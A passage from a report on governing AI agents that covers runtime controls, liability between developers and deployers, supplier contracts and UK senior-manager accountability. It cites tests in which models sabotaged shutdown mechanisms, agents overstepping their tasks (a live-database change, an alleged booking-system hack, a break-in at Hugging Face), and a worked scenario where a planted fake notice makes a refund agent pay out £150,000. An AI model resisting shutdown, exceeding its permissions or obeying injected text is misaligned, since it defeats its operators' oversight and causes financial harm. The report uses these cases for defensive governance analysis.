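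The remaining errors occurred mainly where controls were lightest, with a rate of 1.2% in light mode, 0.3% in standard mode and zero in full mode. About 3.4% of tasks started in the wrong mode, so AgentRunner can move a task to stricter controls partway through, and the agent doing the work can't move it back. The refund agent could follow the same rule. If a claim that seemed simple turned out to involve three orders and a new bank card, the software would send it to a clerk, and the agent couldn't reclassify it as simple.

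A company shouldn't copy the paper's formula for choosing a mode. As printed, it assigns every task that changes data, including mass deletions, to standard mode, although the text requires full controls for changes to many records. The live system presumably follows the text, since it gave 14.9% of tasks full controls.

### If the agent works against its controls

Many of these controls assume that an agent may make mistakes but won't resist correction. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* criticises Berkeley's agent profile for relying on the same assumption in its checkpoints, shutdown procedures and fixed permissions, even though the profile warns that agents may work against such controls. The profile cites tests in which models sabotaged shutdown mechanisms 79 times out of 100. That figure doesn't predict how often a supplier-payment agent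 would do so, but it is a good reason not to assume that an agent able to move £50,000 will cooperate.

An agent with no hostile aims may still bypass a safeguard if it sees the safeguard as an obstacle to finishing its task. Anthropic describes incidents where its coding agent went beyond what users wanted while trying to help them, including an attempt to change a live database.

Stanford Law School recommends requiring approval before sensitive actions, and a way to stop an agent along with any agents it has delegated work to. It also criticises checkpoints, too broadly in the case of agents with a few well-defined tools. A payment, for example, is a distinct request that the bank's software can hold. Stanford's objection, that agents' work doesn't divide into steps where a checkpoint could fit, is stronger for computer-use agents, whose individual clicks may mean little until the task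 is finished. Approval in advance also depends on a person noticing what is wrong, a weakness that Anthropic's experiment exposed.

For the high tier, the retailer should therefore assume that the agent might not cooperate. The systems that enforce its limits, keep its logs and cancel its access should run under accounts that the agent can't use or change. Approvers should see the supplier's invoice and contract, not just the agent's summary of them. Outside testers should check that each limit holds even when the agent doesn't try to obey it. If a limit on the supplier agent works only if the agent chooses to obey it, the retailer should remove the agent's power to pay and let it prepare payments for staff to make.

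## Dividing responsibility among developers, suppliers, deployers and users

Suppose the retailer launches the refund agent without hourly and daily caps on its payments. At ten one night, a customer sends a message containing text formatted like a notice from head office, which instructs the agent to pay £200, without further checks, on any claim that quotes a certain code. The agent saves this instruction in its memory as if it were policy. By six the next morning, the sender's accomplices have submitted 750 claims with the code, and the agent has paid them all, £150,000 in total.

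Three weeks earlier, the model developer's tests had shown that this version often followed instructions formatted as an official notice, but the developer told none of its customers. A clerk on the night shift noticed the surge in refunds but had no authority to stop them.

| Party | What it could have known | What it could have prevented | What it could repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | That this version often obeys fake notices | Some of the risk, by training the model to resist; more of it, by warning customers | The model, but not the loss |
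| Payment company | That refunds from this account had jumped | Some payments, if its service includes holding unusual ones | Recent payments, if it can still recall them |
| Retailer | That strangers' text reaches a model that can pay | Most of the loss, with an hourly cap and an alert | The agent's memory and limits, and some payments |
| Night clerk | That refunds were unusually high | Nothing without authority to stop them | Nothing, beyond phoning a manager |
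| Fraudsters | Everything | Everything | The whole loss, if anyone finds them |

The fraudsters owe all the money, but the retailer will probably never trace most of them. Since the money came out of its account, the retailer bears the loss unless it can make someone else pay.

The retailer also had the easiest way to limit the damage. With an hourly cap of £10,000, the agent could have lost at most £80,000 in eight hours, and about £10,000 if an alert had led someone to stop it within the first hour. But the developer knew about a specific weakness that the retailer could not easily have discovered.

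### Why responsibility is hard to place

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands". When many officials contribute to a decision, it can be hard to find anyone responsible for the result. The think tank interface applies this idea to AI agents, because several companies develop, integrate and deploy them. It adds that agents' unpredictability makes it difficult to show that anyone could have prevented a particular harm.

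In the refund case, each party can truthfully say that the loss also required someone else's failure, but an investigator can still assess the missing cap and the failure to disclose a weakness separately. Responsibility is much harder to assign when nobody can reconstruct what happened. If the fake notice had started with a courier's agent and reached the refund agent through the delivery agent, the companies involved might never agree on where it came from. Srinivasan (2026) argues that most thinking about liability assumes a simple chain of developer, deployer and user. She wants policymakers to require systems that make agents' actions traceable before courts have to improvise.

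In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that people are responsible for a machine only if they can know and control how it will behave. A machine that learns while it operates can do things that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted, so by this traditional test nobody is responsible for them.

This is true of some of the night's events, such as the wording of the notice, which nobody at the retailer could have predicted. But prompt injection is a well-known weakness, so the retailer could predict that some planted text would eventually work, and it didn't need to know the wording to cap the payments. Matthias's argument for a gap is more convincing when nobody had reason to expect even the general kind of harm. A law could still make someone compensate the victim in such a case, but that wouldn't show that anyone deserved blame.

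Green and the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish both describe the opposite danger, that the wrong person gets the blame. Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the human operator of an automated system, who absorbs the blame despite having little control, to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447.

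An internal inquiry could easily conclude that the night clerk saw the surge and did nothing. To blame her fairly, it would have to show that she had the information, time and authority to act, and she lacked the authority. The fault lies with whoever put her on that shift without a way to stop payments.

Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) uses agency law, which deals with people who act for others, and the economics of delegation. Economists have long studied what goes wrong when one person (the principal) delegates work to another (the agent). The agent knows things the principal doesn't, has discretion, and may be disloyal. All three problems appear in the refund case. The retailer couldn't see why the AI agent was paying, had left it to judge each claim, and found that it would follow a stranger's instructions.

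Kolt argues that the usual remedies may not work well on AI agents. An employer can watch a clerk's work and motivate her with a bonus or the threat of dismissal for misconduct. Those incentives have no comparable effect on the refund agent, and watching it is hard because it made a payment every 38 seconds on average. He therefore calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents' activity visible and to assign liability for it.

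Under agency law, a principal is generally bound by what an agent does within the authority it has, or within the authority the principal has led outsiders to believe it has (apparent authority). If the refund agent promises an honest customer £40, the customer could reasonably assume it was allowed to, but the fraudsters couldn't, because they had forged the notice. The doctrine gives sensible results between the retailer and its customers, but it doesn't determine what the developer owes. It also applies to AI agents only by analogy, since they aren't legal persons and can't pay damages.

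If a customer sends her own agent to claim a refund, she becomes the principal. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *Agentic AI Part II*, an article by a US law firm, suggests her responsibility probably depends on what she authorised, what her setup led others to believe, and what confirmations the agent's workflow included. The firm considers these questions unsettled, but some businesses have already taken a position. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan Chase warned on 13 October that customers who give an agent their login details will bear any losses it causes.

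### Negligence

In most countries, someone who suffers harm can sue a person or company that failed to take reasonable care. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) identifies a central dispute over whether companies should be liable for any harm their agents cause (strict liability) or only when they failed to take reasonable precautions.

To decide what is reasonable, a court might use a test from the US judge Learned Hand, under which a company is careless if it omits a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. Suppose the retailer faces a 5% chance each year of an attack like this one, and caps with alerts would cost £2,000 a year and reduce the loss from £150,000 to £10,000. The expected saving is £7,000 a year (0.05 × £140,000), which is more than the £2,000 cost, so leaving them out was careless.

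Under the same test, the developer can be careless too. Suppose it has 10,000 customers in the retailer's position and could halve the chance of an attack by spending £5 million a year on extra training. If none of the customers has caps, the training saves each of them £3,750 on average (0.025 × £150,000), or £37.5 million in total, so the developer should pay for it. If they all have caps, it saves each of them only £250, or £2.5 million in total, so the developer need not pay for it. The precautions the developer should take therefore depend partly on those it can expect its customers to take. A warning email would have cost almost nothing, so it was worth sending in either case.

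These figures are invented, and judges rarely have reliable ones. English courts weigh similar factors without a formula. They rarely let a claimant recover purely financial loss in negligence unless the defendant took on a responsibility towards that claimant. The retailer lost only money, so its best claim against the developer is probably for breach of contract.

*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) argues that AI largely fits existing tort law, which governs compensation for wrongful harm. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, Herbosch sees distinctive difficulties only with complex systems and systems that partly benefit third parties. He favours specific refinements over an overhaul. The refund case mostly supports him, since a court could treat the missing cap as it would a missing lock. The developer's silence about its tests is harder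 to deal with, partly because the retailer might never learn of it.

### What a company's system tells customers

The best-known decision about a company's chatbot concerned a refund. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told him that a customer who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The chatbot's answer linked to a page where the airline said it didn't accept applications after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused to give him the reduced fare.

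In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case at British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Christopher Rivers found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation over information from its chatbot. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers, the tribunal member deciding the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and called it "a remarkable submission". He also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the airline's website against another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

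The decision doesn't bind other courts, and Air Canada defended itself poorly, relying on contract terms that it never produced. Rivers also held the airline liable because it hadn't taken reasonable care, so a company that had tested its chatbot carefully might have a better defence. Even so, if the refund agent tells a customer that she has 60 days to return a kettle when the policy allows 30, the retailer should expect to honour the answer.

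A German court reached a similar result in June 2026, when it held Google liable for its AI search summaries. The court rejected the defence that users can check the answers themselves (Schneier, 2026, *AI and Liability*).

Both cases concern what an AI system told people. Disputes about what agents do are more recent, and the known ones don't settle who bears the loss when an agent makes a mistaken payment. Amazon has sued Perplexity over the Comet browser agent's access to websites. In Australia, a man asked his agent to get him into a full fitness class. Axios reports that the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else from the class.

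### California's ban on blaming the AI

Since 1 January 2026, a defendant in California who developed, modified or used an AI system has been barred from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously, under section 1714.46, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. The section came from the bill AB 316. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025) explains that courts may struggle with such cases because autonomous systems can behave in ways nobody could foresee, while liability often depends on foreseeability and blame. This is close to Matthias's argument.

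Suppose the refund agent sends a Californian customer's address to a stranger, who then robs her. The retailer can't defend itself by saying that the agent acted on its own. But it can still argue that it didn't cause the robbery, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that the developer was partly at fault. The law firm Baker Botts describes the ban on blaming the agent's autonomy as narrow but targeted, and the ban doesn't make anyone automatically liable.

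### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) creates strict liability for defective products, including software. The injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless. The Directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law.

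The Directive does not cover the £150,000, for two reasons. Only individuals can claim, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, or loss of data not used professionally. Financial loss is covered only if it results from one of these. The refund agent also went into service before the rules began to apply.

The Directive would matter more if the retailer started selling a cooking agent under its own name in Ireland next year, and a fault in the agent set a customer's kitchen on fire. The retailer would count as the manufacturer even if another company had built the agent. If a defect in the model had made the agent defective, the model's developer could also be liable, as the maker of a component. The customer could claim the full amount from either the retailer or the developer, which could then seek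 a contribution from the other. The retailer's terms could not exclude her claim.

The rules also give companies a reason to keep good records. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company does not. The company can try to rebut the presumption, but this would be difficult without logs. The developer can avoid liability if it proves that the defect came from the retailer's design or instructions, so the retailer should keep records of those too.

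A second EU proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to sue over careless use of AI, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025, three years after proposing it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026. The centre-right replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. But the Act mainly sets duties for companies, so it doesn't by itself settle who compensates a victim.

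### Whether developers should bear more

Rossini (2026) argued in the online journal *Just Security* on 2 December that important gaps remain in liability for agents, especially for model developers (*When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*). In the same journal in October, Weil (2026) argued for three legal changes to make AI companies answer for what their systems do (*Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*).

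The refund case supports Rossini's conclusion. The developer knew about the weakness and did not disclose it, yet the retailer has no strong claim against the developer. English negligence law rarely covers purely financial loss, the EU's Directive excludes this loss, and California's statute removes only one defence. The retailer can rely on its contract, which the developer probably wrote.

There are good arguments for leaving most of the responsibility with deployers. The retailer chose to let a model that reads strangers' messages pay out money, and only the retailer knew how much it normally refunds in a night. A customer also knows which shop she dealt with, but may not know whose model it uses.

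If a model is open, meaning that anyone can download and run it, the deployer may be the only party a court can reach. The forum post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* proposes making whoever runs or deploys a model liable for what it does, without proof of fault. Under this rule, Google would be liable if it ran the Chinese model Kimi on its own computers. This would stop companies from escaping liability by using an open model. But it is unclear who would be liable for the refund agent, because the developer runs the model on its own computers while the retailer deploys it.

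Ramakrishnan, in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, warns that the threat of lawsuits can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. In the refund case, the developer is worse off in court for having tested its model than if it hadn't. Ramakrishnan wants regulators or neutral experts to check that developers investigate risks properly before harm occurs. He doesn't conclude that deployers should pay instead of developers.

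Self-driving cars are a precedent for moving liability up the supply chain. According to interface, Britain's Automated Vehicles Act shifts liability from the person in the car to the manufacturer or software developer once the car reaches a certain level of autonomy. A carmaker controls the whole vehicle, but the refund agent's developer didn't choose the agent's tools or limits, so the comparison fits a company that sells a finished agent better than one that supplies only the model. That distinction disappears when a developer runs its own agents, as OpenAI did when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in the summer of 2026. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

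A sensible division would make the deployer liable to its customers for the agent's mistakes and let it recover money from suppliers that caused or concealed the fault. The deployer would then have a reason to set the agent's limits carefully, and developers would not benefit from hiding faults. To avoid the problem Ramakrishnan describes, the law could reduce a developer's liability for weaknesses that it found and promptly disclosed.

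### How much developers disclose

A deployer can take precautions against a supplier's weaknesses only if it knows about them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records public information on 30 widely used, general-purpose agents as of 31 December 2025. It has 45 fields for each agent, including eight on safety, evaluation and social impact. Of the 240 entries in those eight fields, 135 (56%) were empty.

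| Finding | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Have a safety report on the agent itself, not just its model | 4 |
| Publish no results from internal safety tests | 25 |
| Have no information on testing by outsiders | 23 |
| Document a way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| Run autonomously with no documented way to stop them | 4 |
| Offer no monitoring of use, or only warnings about usage limits | 12 |

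The four agents with their own safety reports were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. All come from companies that also develop the models the agents run on. Platforms for business agents, the kind a retailer would be most likely to buy, had the most gaps, with 66% of their safety entries empty, compared with 44% for agents in chat applications.

An empty entry means only that Staufer and colleagues found no public information. A supplier may have tested its agent thoroughly but share the results only with customers who sign a confidentiality agreement. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. The sample also leaves out specialised products, such as an agent sold only for handling refunds, and some entries will have changed over the past year.

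One case study, of HubSpot's Breeze, shows why a buyer needs more than public documents. HubSpot supplies the platform and its customers configure the agents, so neither side fully controls or sees what the other contributes. HubSpot reported that an outside firm had tested Breeze's security, but published neither the method nor the results. A retailer considering such a product should ask for the method and results before signing.

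### Contract terms a deployer needs

IMDA recommends that contracts make clear who is responsible for security, performance, data protection and confidentiality. These terms divide responsibility between the companies but don't reduce what the retailer owes its customers.

| Term | What to ask for | How it helps in the £150,000 case |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of model changes | 30 days' notice, with the old version available meanwhile | The retailer can repeat its tests for planted instructions before switching |
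| Access to logs | Requests, answers and tool calls with exact times, kept for 90 days | Shows which message contained the fake notice |
| Security duties | Tests for planted instructions before each release, shared results, and deadlines for fixes | Makes the developer's silence a breach of contract |
| Incident notice | A warning within 24 hours of finding a serious weakness, even without a fix | Gives the retailer nearly three weeks to protect itself |
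| Liability cap | A higher limit for security and notice failures | Lets the retailer recover more of its loss |
| Right to stop | Immediate suspension without penalty, with continued access to logs | Lets the retailer act without the supplier's agreement |

Incident notice would probably have helped the retailer most, and it places little burden on the developer. The clause should cover weaknesses that the developer finds in its own tests. If it covers only "breaches", the developer could wait to notify the retailer until someone had exploited the weakness. The developer may worry that a warning will help attackers, so the contract can require the retailer to keep it confidential.

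A cap on a developer's liability matters only if the developer's share of a loss exceeds it. Suppose the retailer loses £150,000, and its contract limits the developer's liability to one year's fees of £60,000. Even if a court found the developer wholly responsible, the retailer would still bear at least £90,000 of the loss. If the court put 30% of the loss on the developer, its share would be £45,000, which is below the cap. The retailer could ask for a separate limit of £150,000 for security failures.

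A retailer whose agent issues refunds should also check which losses the supplier's contract excludes. Suppliers often exclude "indirect or consequential" loss, and the two sides could dispute whether that includes refunds the agent paid to fraudsters. A clause stating that wrongly paid refunds count as direct loss avoids this dispute. In England, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 can make an unreasonable limit in a supplier's standard terms unenforceable, but a retailer shouldn't rely on a court finding the limit unreasonable.

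If the retailer sells agents in the EU, it should also watch for a clause that waives its right to recover compensation from a small supplier. The new Directive allows this waiver when a company builds a small firm's software into its product. Agreeing to it may be a reasonable way to help a small supplier get started, but it leaves the retailer to bear the whole loss.

### When a supplier refuses

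A retailer that spends £60,000 a year has little chance of changing a large developer's standard terms. Switching suppliers may not help much, because the new supplier's agent could depend on the same developer. Staufer and colleagues found that almost all the agents in their index relied on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models.

IMDA advises an organisation to reassess whether the agent still meets its risk tolerance when a contract leaves gaps. If a product lacks features for security or control, the organisation should consider another product, build its own or narrow what the agent does. The retailer can also replace some of the missing terms with its own controls:

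- If the developer won't give notice of changes, the retailer can run 200 fixed test claims every morning and pause payments if the results shift.
- If the developer won't share logs, the retailer can pass every request through its own software and record what goes in and what comes back.
- If the developer won't raise its liability cap, the retailer can reduce the most it could lose. A night-time limit of £2,500 an hour would keep an eight-hour loss to £20,000, even if nobody noticed until morning.

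The last of these would sometimes make genuine customers wait until clerks arrived. Insurance is another option, but the retailer would need to check that its policy covers payments its own agent was tricked into making. Many fraud policies date from before companies used agents, and an insurer could argue that nobody stole the money because the retailer's own system sent it.

Nothing fully replaces a warning about weaknesses that only the developer knows. The retailer can run its own attacks on the agent, but it has fewer testers than the developer and can't examine the model's training. If the developer refuses to give such warnings, the retailer should assume that planted text will sometimes manipulate the agent, and limit what the agent can do accordingly.

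A retailer that built its own refund agent and controls the payment credentials can more easily do without a contractual right to stop the agent than one using a finished agent that runs on the seller's computers and connects to the bank through the seller's account. If the seller won't provide logs or a way to stop the finished agent immediately, the retailer should not connect it to payments and should use it only to draft decisions for clerks.

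## Assigning responsibility inside the organisation

Contracts can settle which company pays for the £150,000 loss. The retailer still has to decide which of its own people should have set an hourly cap, who should have noticed the payments climbing, and who could have stopped them that night.

### From the agent owner to the board

The agent owner is accountable for one agent from the first proposal until someone cancels its last credential. Helen Marsh, the refunds manager, owns the refund agent. She keeps its register entry correct, reads the alerts and the daily sample, explains disputed decisions, makes sure trained clerks are available to approve claims, and asks for changes when the limits no longer suit the work.

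The person responsible for an agent doesn't need to be able to build it. In a case study in IMDA's framework, PwC Singapore divides responsibility for three agents that draft parts of internal reports. A "use case owner" confirms that the agents suit their purpose and that people oversee them. A technical team designs the agents and manages model changes, a technology risk team advises on controls, and the staff who use the drafts have to check them.

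The owner should come from the department that uses the agent, because a refunds manager, for example, can tell whether a claim is valid. But her department also benefits from fast, cheap refunds, so someone outside it has to judge whether the agent is safe enough. IMDA's example division of responsibilities covers leaders, product teams, cybersecurity teams and users, but not an independent risk function or internal audit. Banks normally have both, and the table below adds them.

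| Level | Decides | Must be told | Can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent owner | Daily running within approved limits; when to restart after a stop | Serious alerts at once; disputes and sample results daily | The agent |
| Product team | Design, tests and how software enforces the limits | Faults and planned model changes | A release that fails its tests |
| Security team | Minimum protections; how to test for attacks | Attempted intrusions and suppliers' weaknesses | Any agent's access |
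| Independent risk function | The risk tier; whether the evidence supports a launch | Every proposed change, and near misses | A launch or a change |
| Internal audit | What to examine, and when | Whatever it asks for | Nothing directly; it reports to the board |
| Executive | Permitted uses, budgets and who owns each agent | Overdue tests, and incidents above a set size | Any agent or type of use |
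| Board | How much risk to accept in total; a few exceptional agents | A short set of figures each quarter; grave incidents within a day | Any use, by instructing the executive |

The risk function challenges the refund agent's launch before it happens. Internal audit later checks whether that challenge was good enough, so the auditor can't have taken part in it. If a small company has neither function, a manager from another department can make the challenge and an outside accountant can do the audit.

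### One name for each decision

Even with the table of levels, people could disagree about who is accountable for a particular decision, so the retailer names one accountable role for each of the refund agent's main decisions.

| Decision | Accountable role | What that person must see first | Who else can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | Head of customer service | Test results, risk tier, legal check and remaining risks | Risk function; security team |
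| A new tool, such as store credit | Head of customer service | A fresh risk assessment, and the results of attempts to misuse the tool | Risk function; security team |
| A higher refund limit, from £200 to £500 | Finance director | The most the agent could then lose in an hour and in a day | Risk function |
| A model update | Agent owner | Safety and fairness tests on the new version | Product team; security team |
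| A shutdown | Refunds supervisor on duty | An alert or a reasonable suspicion | Nobody |

The finance director should decide whether to raise the agent's refund limit to £500, because an agent that makes 2,000 payments a day could then pay out £1 million daily if there were no daily cap. The head of customer service may approve refunds of up to £1,000, but the retailer gave her that authority for refunds she would consider one at a time.

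The most junior person in the table is responsible for shutting down the agent because she will be there when it needs to be stopped. At night, someone on the shift must hold the supervisor's role, even if that person is usually a clerk. A mistaken shutdown delays some refunds until morning, which does much less harm than eight hours of fraud. Restarting the agent can wait until the owner is available.

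Several people can work on a decision, and some can veto it, without sharing accountability for it. Problems arise when the accountable column lists two people. If Marsh and the product manager both answer for model updates, each can reasonably assume that the other has read the test results. If they disagree about suspending the agent, it keeps running while they argue, and each can blame the other afterwards.

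Some experimental evidence supports this. In 1968 the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané let students overhear what sounded like another student having a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the fit ended. The figure fell to 62% when they believed one other person was listening, and to 31% with four others. The percentages won't transfer from students in an emergency to managers with written duties, but a single extra listener made a large difference, and the retailer's two managers would have the same reason to wait.

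Naming two people can work if each is accountable for the whole decision and can act without the other, as in a job-share, but few companies that name two people intend that arrangement.

### What makes accountability real

Listing an owner in a register changes little if that person can't affect what the agent does. Marsh needs authority to stop the agent without asking permission. The night clerk lacked that authority, and so would an owner who had to persuade the IT department first.

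The person responsible for an agent needs to hear about problems while she can still act on them. If the agent can lose £10,000 an hour, a report at nine the next morning comes too late to prevent the overnight losses. An alert within ten minutes, sent to her or to a deputy who is awake, leaves time to decide what to do.

It is harder to specify what Marsh needs to know. She should know what the agent can change, which limits are enforced by software, how the agent has failed in tests, and what would happen to customers if she switched it off. She doesn't need to know how a language model works internally.

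Finally, the owner has to face consequences if she neglects the job. If her bonus depends on lowering the cost of refunds and takes no account of wrong ones, the retailer is paying her to overlook mistakes. But punishing her for every error the agent makes would teach her to hide errors. It is better to judge her on how she acted on the information she had. She has done her job if she stops the agent over what turns out to be a false alarm. Ignoring three overdue tests is neglect, even if no harm results.

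Suppose the retailer grows and one manager becomes the owner of 200 agents. She has authority over all of them and would suffer if one failed badly, but whether she has time to know anything about them depends on their risk tiers. Say she works 1,600 hours a year, and proper ownership takes one hour a year for a low-tier agent, 100 for a middle-tier one and 300 for a high-tier one.

| Her 200 agents | Hours needed each year | Owners needed |
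|---|---|---|
| All low tier | 200 | 1, with time to spare |
| 150 low, 45 middle, 5 high | 6,150 | 4 |
| All middle tier | 20,000 | 13 |

The hours are guesses, and each company would need its own estimates. Limiting the number of agents per owner wouldn't reliably limit the owner's workload, since 200 meeting-summary agents could be less work than three refund agents. The number of agents is also a poor guide when they are copies. If 200 shops each run an identical stock agent with the same tools and limits, the owner has only one design to understand, although a fault in it could affect every shop at once.

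The retailer can check in half an hour whether an owner has too many agents. Someone picks ten of her agents at random and asks her, without warning, what each can change, what its limit is, how it last went wrong and how she would stop it. If she can't answer these questions about several of them, she doesn't know those agents well enough to oversee them, even though she is listed as their owner.

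### How UK finance attaches duties to people

The law requires British financial firms to do much of this. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime began with banks in 2016, after regulators had struggled to hold individual executives responsible for failures in the 2008 financial crisis. It now covers most firms that the FCA authorises. It does not cover the retailer, but it would cover a bank that bought the refund agent's software to settle disputed card payments.

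That bank allocates each key area of its business to a senior manager, whose appointment needs a regulator's approval. A Statement of Responsibilities records what each manager answers for. If the bank breaks a rule in the area that handles card disputes, the FCA can act against that area's senior manager personally for not taking reasonable steps to prevent it. So can the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' soundness. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, she can also breach the regulators' conduct rules, which require her to take reasonable steps to keep her area of the business under effective control. The penalties include fines and bans.

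Sheldon Mills, who led the FCA's Mills Review, thinks personal accountability is particularly useful when firms are racing to adopt AI. A firm may come to treat fines as a cost of growing quickly, but a manager is less likely to do so if she could lose her own career.

Mills judged that the regime works well while AI is a tool, a collaborator or an adviser to a person who decides. It becomes harder to apply when the AI prepares actions for a person to authorise, and hardest when the AI acts within limits and people only monitor it. Senior managers then remain accountable, but may struggle to show that anyone had meaningful control. The refund agent works at both of these last two levels, since a person approves a £350 refund but only monitors a £35 one. The regime is therefore hardest to apply to the routine work that agents do in bulk.

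### Why there is no senior manager for AI

Mondaq's *When AI meets the Consumer Duty* describes two options regulators raised for a special AI role: a prescribed responsibility for AI that one senior manager would hold, and a certification requirement like the one for staff who run trading algorithms. The Bank of England's *FS2/23*, a summary of responses published in 2023, reports that respondents considered firms' existing governance and the regime sufficient for AI risks. Most of those who gave that answer would have been subject to any new rule. The FCA and PRA were still declining to create the role when they gave evidence to the Treasury Committee's inquiry, which reported in January 2026.

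The case against having an AI chief is fairly strong. She would have to answer for lending, insurance claims and complaints without running any of them, and the managers who do run them could begin to treat a biased lending agent as her problem. Under the present rules, each manager answers for her own area, whatever tools her staff use. Addleshaw Goddard expects attention to fall mostly on the chief operations function, which is normally responsible for technology, and on the chief risk function. But the firm doubts that other managers could avoid responsibility by pointing to those two.

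Under this arrangement, nobody is required to notice that lending, claims and complaints all depend on the same model. The PRA has partly addressed this gap. From March 2027, banks must report serious operational incidents and their important suppliers, including AI suppliers, and the PRA expects the chief operations officer to take overall responsibility for the incident reporting. Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) criticises this as a "quasi-prescribed responsibility" introduced indirectly.

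### "Reasonable steps" when the supplier changes the model

Suppose the developer replaces the model behind the bank's dispute agent. The bank tested the old model thoroughly, but the new one rejects 8% of genuine disputes, and nobody notices for three weeks. Did the senior manager take reasonable steps?

An enforcement case from before the current wave of AI offers a little guidance. In 2018, many customers of the British bank TSB lost access to their accounts when it moved them to a new computer system. In 2023 the PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he hadn't taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB properly supervised the supplier that built and ran the system, including getting enough assurance that the supplier was ready. A manager who accepts a developer's release note as proof that a new model is safe would be in a similar position.

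Addleshaw Goddard reads the older cases as requiring managers to consider what a tool is for, know what it depends on, test it, approve it carefully and monitor its performance. HSF Kramer, another law firm, concludes from the Mills Review that checks at launch won't be enough, and that firms should track drift and outliers continuously and be able to show what their senior managers did. For the Friday update, the manager would be in a good position, even if she hadn't predicted the fault, if the contract required the supplier to give notice, a fixed set of test disputes ran every morning, a jump in rejections sent cases to staff, and she had acted on the first warning. If the supplier gave no notice and she had arranged no tests, she would have little evidence of oversight.

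In a harder case from Addleshaw Goddard, a senior manager approves an AI tool that tested well, after being advised that it will sometimes behave unexpectedly in ways nobody can yet prevent. The tool cuts the average wait from a month to two days. In 95% of cases the customer gets the same outcome as before, but in the other 5% the tool fails badly. The law firm sees strong arguments that the manager isn't personally culpable for approving it, but considers the point arguable under the current rules.

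With 10,000 customers, 5% is 500 people. Approving the tool could have been reasonable on the evidence she had, but leaving it running after the first 50 serious complaints would not have been. The example also assumes that the known risk was worth taking for the customers who bore it, and sparing most people a month's wait may not justify serious harm to a few.

Opinions also differ on how much a senior manager has to understand. The Treasury Committee heard that models' lack of explainability makes it hard for managers to show that they understand and control the risks. HCR Law's *FCA’s AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026) reports the complaint that holding people accountable for systems they don't fully understand is too burdensome, and the FCA's reply that expecting them to understand is reasonable. Nobody can reliably explain why a model produced a particular sentence, but a manager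 should know what an agent may do, how often it fails and who gets hurt before approving it.

### What guidance managers had by December 2026

The Treasury Committee asked the FCA to publish comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of 2026, including on how much assurance senior managers need. In July, Mills recommended that the FCA clarify how accountability applies as AI becomes more autonomous, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes Mills Review into AI* (2026). He also said firms believed that clearer guidance on reasonable steps would make them more confident about adopting such systems.

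The FCA's October examples of good and poor practice treat governance and accountability as one of three main areas, as the law firm Latham & Watkins explains in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, thought the examples did little to clarify what the regulator expects (Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026)). The November statement on agents confirmed that regulatory obligations stay with the business and its senior managers, as Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reported. Their responsibility was already fairly clear, and the statement leaves the standard they must meet mostly unchanged.

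Managers may not have long to work this out, because lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* expect supervision and enforcement to follow from failings the FCA found at more than 200 firms. The UK government and both regulators also want to halve the regime's regulatory burden while keeping individual accountability robust, according to *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime Consultation Response*. Less paperwork needn't weaken accountability, but a manager who cut her records of tests and decisions would lose her best defence.

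The retailer could adopt the most useful part of the regime at no cost. Each agent owner and her manager would sign a one-page statement listing what the owner is responsible for, what she can stop and who takes over when she is away.

### Directors' duties in US company law

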